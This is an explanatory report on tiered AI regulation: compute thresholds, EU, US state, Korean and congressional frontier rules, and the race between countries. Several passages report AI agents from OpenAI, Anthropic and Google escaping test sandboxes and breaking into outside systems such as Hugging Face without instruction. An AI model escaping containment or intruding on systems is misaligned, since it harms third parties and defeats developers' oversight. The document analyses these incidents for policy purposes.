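# Should AI rules get stricter as models get more capable, and what does a global race do to national rules?

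## What tiered AI regulation is, and where the race between countries comes in

Tiered AI regulation is law that sorts AI models, or the companies that develop them, into classes with different duties. Developers in the lower classes may have to do little more than some paperwork. Those in the highest class usually have to assess their models for dangerous abilities, report serious accidents and keep a written plan for managing risk. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws of this kind since 2024. Meanwhile, the United States and China have been competing to build the most capable AI, which raises the concern that a country may put itself at a disadvantage by placing duties on its strongest developers that its rivals do not.

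### The basic terms

These laws deal mostly with general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A general-purpose model learns from very large amounts of data with no particular task set in advance, and other companies can then build it into many kinds of products. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such models with one that only looks for faulty components on a production line.

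A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since surpassed all three. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act similarly defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a literal reading, an unchanged model could drop out of the top class because a rival had released a better one. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, accepts that membership of the class may change as the state of the art advances.

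Applying a definition like that requires a measurement, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as multiplying two numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need just under twelve days. When the Commission explained the rule, it put the cost of training a model above the threshold in the tens of millions.

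The 10^25 figure is a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever is above a fixed value of some quantity. A compute threshold uses training compute, while a capability threshold uses test results, such as those from tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Training compute matters to legislators only as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what they care about. A minimum driving age works the same way, since legislators care about maturity but age is easier to check. The EU AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

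Timing is much of the reason to use training compute, even though it is only an approximation. Developers have to budget for compute, so they can estimate it before training starts. Test results come only once the model exists, and nobody can count the people a model affects until after its release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is hard to require developers to handle training data well if they learn only after release that the requirement applied. They still would not rely on compute alone, and they argue that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

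### Use, capability and size

A law can base its tiers on the risk of a use, the capability of a model or the size of a company, and people debating AI regulation often switch between these.

Use-based regulation grades AI systems by what they do and to whom. Software that sorts job applications gets heavy duties and a spam filter gets none, whichever model they run on. The European Commission explains the EU's "high-risk" label in these terms, saying it covers a limited number of systems that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights.

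Capability grading classifies a model by what it could do, regardless of how it is used. A model that can find serious security flaws in software falls in the top class even if every current customer uses it to write emails.

Company size is the oldest of these criteria. Rules based on it, known as entity-based regulation, depend on features such as revenue, headcount or research spending. American labor law, for example, exempts many businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties.

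These gradings can rank the same product very differently. A two-person start-up that sells hiring software built on a modest model ranks high by use and near the bottom by capability and size. A carmaker whose chatbot answers questions about the owner's manual ranks high by size, though the chatbot is harmless. A frontier model that a laboratory has trained but not yet released has no customers, so a strictly use-based approach would find little to regulate. Headcount can mislead for small companies too. Bommasani and colleagues note that DeepSeek, and by some measures OpenAI and Anthropic, were small companies with very influential models.

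One law can also use several of these at once. The EU's AI law grades AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. So the start-up with the hiring software and the laboratory with the frontier model both have duties under it, for unrelated reasons.

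### Why laws use tiers at all: the case of banks

Banking is a familiar example of rules that get stricter as firms get larger. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to hold large banks to stricter standards than small ones and to tighten those standards further as a bank's size and risk grow. One reason is that the failure of a very large bank can cause other banks to fail, while the failure of a small one hurts its owners and some of its customers. The other is that a small lender could be bankrupted by the cost of a compliance department that a very large bank could easily afford.

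The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes the resulting tiers. They begin at $100 billion in assets, with further steps at $250 billion and $700 billion, though a bank can also move up by taking on certain kinds of risk. The top tier is for "global systemically important" banks, and American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* puts their number at eight. The Federal Reserve assigns banks to this tier not by assets alone but by a score with five equally weighted parts: size, ties to other institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. A bank that scores 130 points or more must hold extra capital, which is money that can absorb losses, and the requirement rises with the score. Using a crude number for the first sorting and a more careful measure for the top tier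 is close to what Bommasani and colleagues suggest for training compute.

The history of this ladder shows that thresholds go out of date after a legislature sets them. Congress first set the entry threshold at $50 billion and later raised it to $250 billion, leaving the Federal Reserve some discretion to apply the rules down to $100 billion. In December 2026 the Federal Reserve was considering whether to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Companies also learn to adjust the figures that regulators measure. Some of the figures behind the top-tier score come from a single day each year, which gives a bank a reason to adjust its books around that day. The Federal Reserve has proposed using averages over the year instead.

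Tiered rules can also do harm if the threshold is in the wrong place. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, was below the $250 billion threshold. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers, its own supervisors, and the looser tiering that followed the change in the law, which it found had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive. But it conceded in the same review, as the ABA Banking Journal reported, that tougher requirements might not have saved the bank, so the collapse is not a clear argument against lenient tiers.

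The parallel with AI has limits. A bank's assets are measured in dollars, but there is no equally settled unit for what a model can do. Banking supervisors also have an international forum, the Basel Committee, which has existed since the 1970s and publishes a common method for scoring the largest banks. A regulator in Washington who tightens the rules for a big bank knows that regulators abroad are using a similar standard. Frontier AI has no such common standard, so other countries' behavior affects AI law more than it affects bank law.

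### Two questions, and where they meet

Whether duties should rise with capability depends on whether more capable models are more dangerous, or whether the danger comes from who uses them and for what. It also depends on whether lawmakers can write a test that identifies the more capable models. Both questions would arise even if only one country built AI.

Whether a country can impose such duties without losing too much ground to rivals depends on how much the duties slow a developer down, how close the rival is, and whether the rival would also have shown restraint if asked. The same question arises for any burdensome rule, tiered or flat.

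People can answer these two questions independently. Someone may think in principle that more capable models should face stricter rules, but oppose those rules until China imposes them too. Someone else may think that capability is a poor basis for law, but still reject the race as a reason to have no law.

In practice, the two questions are hard to separate because the top tier covers the companies a government is counting on if it wants its country to lead in AI. Tiers are popular in domestic politics largely because they spare small firms, universities and start-ups. That leaves very few developers in the top tier; the European Commission said "a handful of companies" made the models in its highest class. Rules for frontier models therefore put nearly all of their cost on the country's leading developers, while rules for hiring software spread it over thousands of vendors and employers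 that the national lead doesn't depend on.

The race objection holds that a country should not restrain its own developers because rivals will not restrain theirs. It has most force in the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. A government with few frontier developers of its own mostly regulates foreign companies, and it has more reason to fear that they will withhold their products than that it will lose a lead.

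Some of the people who run these companies feel both pressures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may just hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

### What raised the stakes in 2026

Much of this was fairly abstract until two events in 2026.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its testing of the model, gives the model's skill in computer security as the main reason. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Defenders need that ability so they can repair software, but attackers could use it to break in. Anthropic therefore limited access to a group of organizations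 that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. These included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

Anthropic had built a general-purpose model with broad gains in programming, reasoning and research, and its hacking skill came with those gains. This is a problem for a purely use-based law, since there was no hacking product to classify. It is also a small problem for capability thresholds, because Anthropic's own written policy ties safeguards to what its models can do, yet according to a footnote in the system card, that policy did not require the company to hold the model back. Management decided to hold it back anyway. Models of this strength did not stay restricted for long. On June 9, according to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released a model of the same class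 to the public, with safeguards that pass high-risk requests to a less capable model.

The second event was an accident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models running as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. No human had told them to do this. OpenAI at first called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. By late August, the company was calling it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

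The scale of the attack and the delay in identifying its source alarmed people. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the records and found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from July 7 to July 13. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. On July 17, after Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

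Amodei grants that the incident hurt nobody and caused minimal economic loss, but he worries that a group of equally badly behaved and much more capable agents might be six to twelve months away. He heads a competing laboratory, and he uses this forecast in his essay to argue for slowing down. It is less open to argument that a research model OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and this fact bears directly on how to write a tiered law. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a plain reading, duties that begin when a model reaches the market would have begun too late here.

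People on every side have found support for their views in the incident. It looks like evidence for capability tiers, because weaker models could not have done it. It also looks like a failure of one company's monitoring, which a rule about companies could address without measuring any model's capabilities. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be able to do the same. Advocates of restraint will see that as a reason to adopt rules sooner, while opponents will reply that rules for American laboratories do nothing about a model somebody else has already published.

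This debate has four positions. Some people think legal duties should grow with a model's capability. Others would base those duties on uses, companies or actual harms rather than capability. Supporters of the race objection think a country should not hold back its own developers while its rivals press ahead. Their opponents accept that the race is real but still favor restraint, by agreement if possible and alone if necessary. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether a legal threshold can keep track of capability, whether safety duties would make a country lose its lead, whether governments have changed their rules because of rivals, and whether international coordination has changed what governments do at home.

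## How current laws and bills tie duties to the power of a model

A law that grades models by their power must specify what puts a model in the upper tier, what its developer must do, when those duties start (during training, when the company uses the model internally, or at release), and who can enforce them. Lawmakers have mostly copied one another on what puts a model in the upper tier. The EU, California, New York, South Korea and the main bills in the US Congress all start from training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP nearly everywhere else. Lawmakers agree much less on what the duties are, when they start and who can enforce them.

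### The EU AI Act

The EU's upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the rule, places a model in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption that the model belongs in the EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk, and the European Commission can add models trained with less. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this threshold as initial. The Commission can change it, and people disagree about whether it should.

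Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Act's preamble, developers are expected to know this before training ends, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, so the notice can be due before there is a finished model to test.

When submitting the notice, the developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the compute. The argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait at least six months and bring new reasons.

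The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets
- the quality and size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
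- results on benchmarks and other tests of ability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The last two items have little to do with a model's ability. A mediocre model could in principle enter the top class because much of European industry had built on it.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must test their models (including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect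 both the models and the hardware they run on from attack. None of these articles requires a company to get the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

These duties are very general, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance, while one that refuses has to do so by other means. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories agree to write a framework stating which risks they will accept, and to send the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, a report on each new model by the time of release. The chapter also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

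The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and issue fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum. The AI Office can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. It has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

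### Does the EU law cover a model that is still in testing?

In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face, which immediately put these powers in doubt. Article 3(63) of the Act excludes research models from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) exempts research before release from the Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.

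The Commission nevertheless says that a provider's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The two positions can be reconciled for a model that a company later sells, since its duties can reach back to the training, but they are hard to reconcile for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

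Anthropic disclosed a case similar to OpenAI's, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests were part of a wider round sent to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external testing, and how providers monitor the use of their models.

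Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, describes a legal dispute over whether the EU AI Act applies when an agent escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said this changes once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

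A second theory goes further, and holds that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An escape would then be evidence of a breach, but the breach itself would have happened inside the laboratory, where the exemption is clearest.

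The Act's wording supports Scannell's view on tests that stay contained, but it is less clear on escapes. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and agents that break into a working company are certainly operating in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data about a system's intended use, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around when something goes on the market. It is poorly suited to a model that causes damage without ever having been a product. The Commission would have an easier case over any model involved that OpenAI was already selling in Europe.

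The Commission has at least accepted that tests can create a duty to report. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an accident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

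Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, its remedies may be hard to apply. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company ordered to restrict a model can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify precautions, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

### American law: a revoked order and the states

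The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies that were training a model above that level, or planned to, to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a threshold a thousand times lower. The order did not forbid anything. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, but by then 10^26 had become the default threshold for Americans drafting AI rules.

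Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

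All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model at release and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

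SB 53 covers what happens inside an AI laboratory more clearly than the EU law does, but its reporting rule has a gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the part on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

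New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As first passed, it identified large developers by how much they had spent on training compute. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that with California's approach, which applies a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, then one of $500 million in revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

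### Bills in Congress

No federal law now ties duties to compute, though Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined rules for frontier models with provisions on cybersecurity, AI education and fraud. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while leaving their laws on the use of AI in place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, could displace three state laws on frontier developers.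 LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The frontier part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as part of the same broader framework. The act is the most finely tiered of the American proposals, with three levels of duty.

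The lowest level of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report on each model's uses, limits and risk assessments by the time of release. They must also report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if it hurts nobody, which is not the case in California. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20, so under the bill its report would have been due on July 23.

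A developer counts as "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit each year, register with the Under Secretary, and report regularly on the risks of the models it uses internally. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private evaluator that reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

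Developers have to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing would stay at the lowest level, however dangerous its research was, unless it had affiliates with revenue.

The standard for "adequate" is a balancing test, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves much to the evaluator's judgment. A model that promised new medicines could pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful model to fail.

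Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and each renewal would need a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Fines would run up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order, and willful defiance would be a crime.

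This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill limits the government as well as developers. It would also override closely related state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State laws on how companies use AI would remain in force.

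The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Yet it also requires this official to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less compute and are therefore a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

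In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would put every model above 10^26 operations through a testing program at the Department of Energy, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer that did not take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to requiring permission before release. Neither bill has become law.

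Anthropic has also written a bill and has been circulating it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the developer contests the order afterward. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

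The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system that has one of the "precursor" traits on a list. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the triggers in the other bills, its trigger is based almost entirely on capability, and it leads to a ban rather than paperwork and audits. The bill's reach depends heavily on how it describes the traits. *Reason* magazine argued in November, in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", that the bill would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law either.

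### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU law, it has separate rules for sensitive uses and for powerful models. Its safety duties apply above a level of training compute, which a government decree set at 10^26 operations. Under the decree, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks with wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A Korean regulator therefore has to judge whether each model meets these conditions before the duties apply.

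A company that meets the test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. That amount is negligible for a developer that can afford 10^26 operations, so any force the law has comes from the ministry's orders and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

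### The schemes side by side

The table covers the laws and bills with a compute threshold, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | What triggers the tier | Main duties | Stage | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | From the start of training, on the Commission's reading; disputed for unreleased models | AI Office; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
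| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Before and during training | Department of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Model and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Release, plus internal use for large developers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
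| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, then $500 million in annual revenue | Close to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents | Close to California's | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 plus tests of technology and impact | Manage risks, monitor accidents, report to the ministry | Whole life of the system | Ministry of Science and ICT; fines up to 30 million won | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
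| FRONTIER Act | 10^26; two higher levels by revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports, then a framework and audits, then a licensed evaluator | Release and internal use; emergency orders can also stop development | Department of Commerce, federal and state attorneys general; up to $10 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Take part in federal testing | Before release | Department of Energy; at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |

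### A worked example

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers, the parameters in the model and the tokens in its training data. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. The usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula includes only the parameters in use.

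Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was trained at roughly this scale. The total is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the threshold used elsewhere.

Suppose first that the developer is a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue and a lot of investors' money. If it wants to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass 10^25, and then meet the duties in both Article 53 and Article 55. The Code of Practice lets small companies comply in simpler ways but does not exempt them. The maximum fine of €15 million exceeds the start-up's annual revenue, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The start-up's best option is rebuttal, because much stronger models have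 come out since 2024 and it could reasonably argue that its own no longer matches the most advanced ones.

This start-up has no frontier duties in California, New York or South Korea. It would have had nothing to report under Executive Order 14110, and it would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Some ordinary rules still apply, such as South Korea's requirement to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

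If the same model belonged to a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over the past three years, the company's EU duties would be the same, but the maximum fine would rise to 3% of turnover, or about $300 million. In the United States and South Korea, the company would still have no frontier duties for this model. The American revenue tests apply only to developers that have already passed the compute test, so money alone never puts a company in a higher tier.

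A model with three times as many parameters, trained on the same data, would take a total of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American and Korean threshold. The developer could also reach that threshold without a bigger model by adding 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of later training to the original one, since both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later training.

Under California law, the start-up would then have to publish a report when it releases the model and promptly report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be at the lowest level and would have only 72 hours to make similar reports. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would have the same duties as the largest laboratories and would have to submit its model for federal testing. In South Korea, its duties would depend on whether the ministry considered the model advanced and risky enough.

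California would require the large company to publish a framework and submit quarterly summaries of its internal risks, and from January New York would require much the same. The FRONTIER Act would class the company as a very large developer and require an annual audit. A licensed evaluator could see its unredacted records on request, and the Commerce Secretary could order it to stop using the model, even internally.

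## The case for scaling duties with capability

People who want stricter rules for more capable models argue that some very severe harms are possible only with a model that has certain abilities. A general-purpose model has those abilities before anyone decides what to use it for, and very few companies can build such a model. They conclude that a law that puts its duties on those companies can address the danger while leaving nearly everyone else alone.

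*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and influential version of this argument. Its contributors worked at universities and research institutes as well as at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

### The argument, step by step

A model that can only repeat what is in a library book is little help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues would call an ability dangerous only if access to it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. Their examples are helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out exceptionally powerful cyberattacks, producing persuasive disinformation for individual targets, and evading human control. By their standard, a weak model poses little risk of this kind, however many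 people use it.

In 2023 these were mostly forecasts, and the paper acknowledged that the models then in use did not seem to have such abilities. Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face have since made the forecast about hacking look right. The disinformation example is weaker, because a less capable model can also write propaganda and, as the paper concedes, the same text may be harmless or harmful depending on who publishes it. The argument is strongest for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any malicious person's hands.

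These abilities arrive with the general model. Developers train a model on a huge range of text, and it picks up skills that nobody specifically asked for. Anderljung and colleagues describe sudden improvements in particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, as models grew, although they note that other researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. Users also find abilities that the developer missed. For example, they discovered that a model solves some problems much better if they tell it to reason step by step.

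It is hard to rely only on rules about how AI models are used. Such rules can cover the hospitals, banks and police forces that buy a model, because regulators know who they are. They do much less to restrain criminal gangs or hostile governments, which will not seek regulators' approval.

Few developers can build leading AI models. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that creating one in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished model cost far less. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build one, so developers are easier to regulate than users.

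But abilities spread beyond the company that first develops them. Meta released its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

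Rules for the leading developers therefore provide only a limited delay, which is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. The paper compares this delay to keeping a newly found software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. Because thieves can steal a model before its release, the paper calls for duties to begin during development.

If the danger is concentrated in a few models, a single rule for everyone works badly. As with banks, a rule strict enough for the largest companies may bankrupt the smallest, and one that a start-up can afford will be too weak for a frontier laboratory. This proportionality argument appeals to politicians who otherwise dislike regulation. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The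 House bill would require officials to set thresholds that cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

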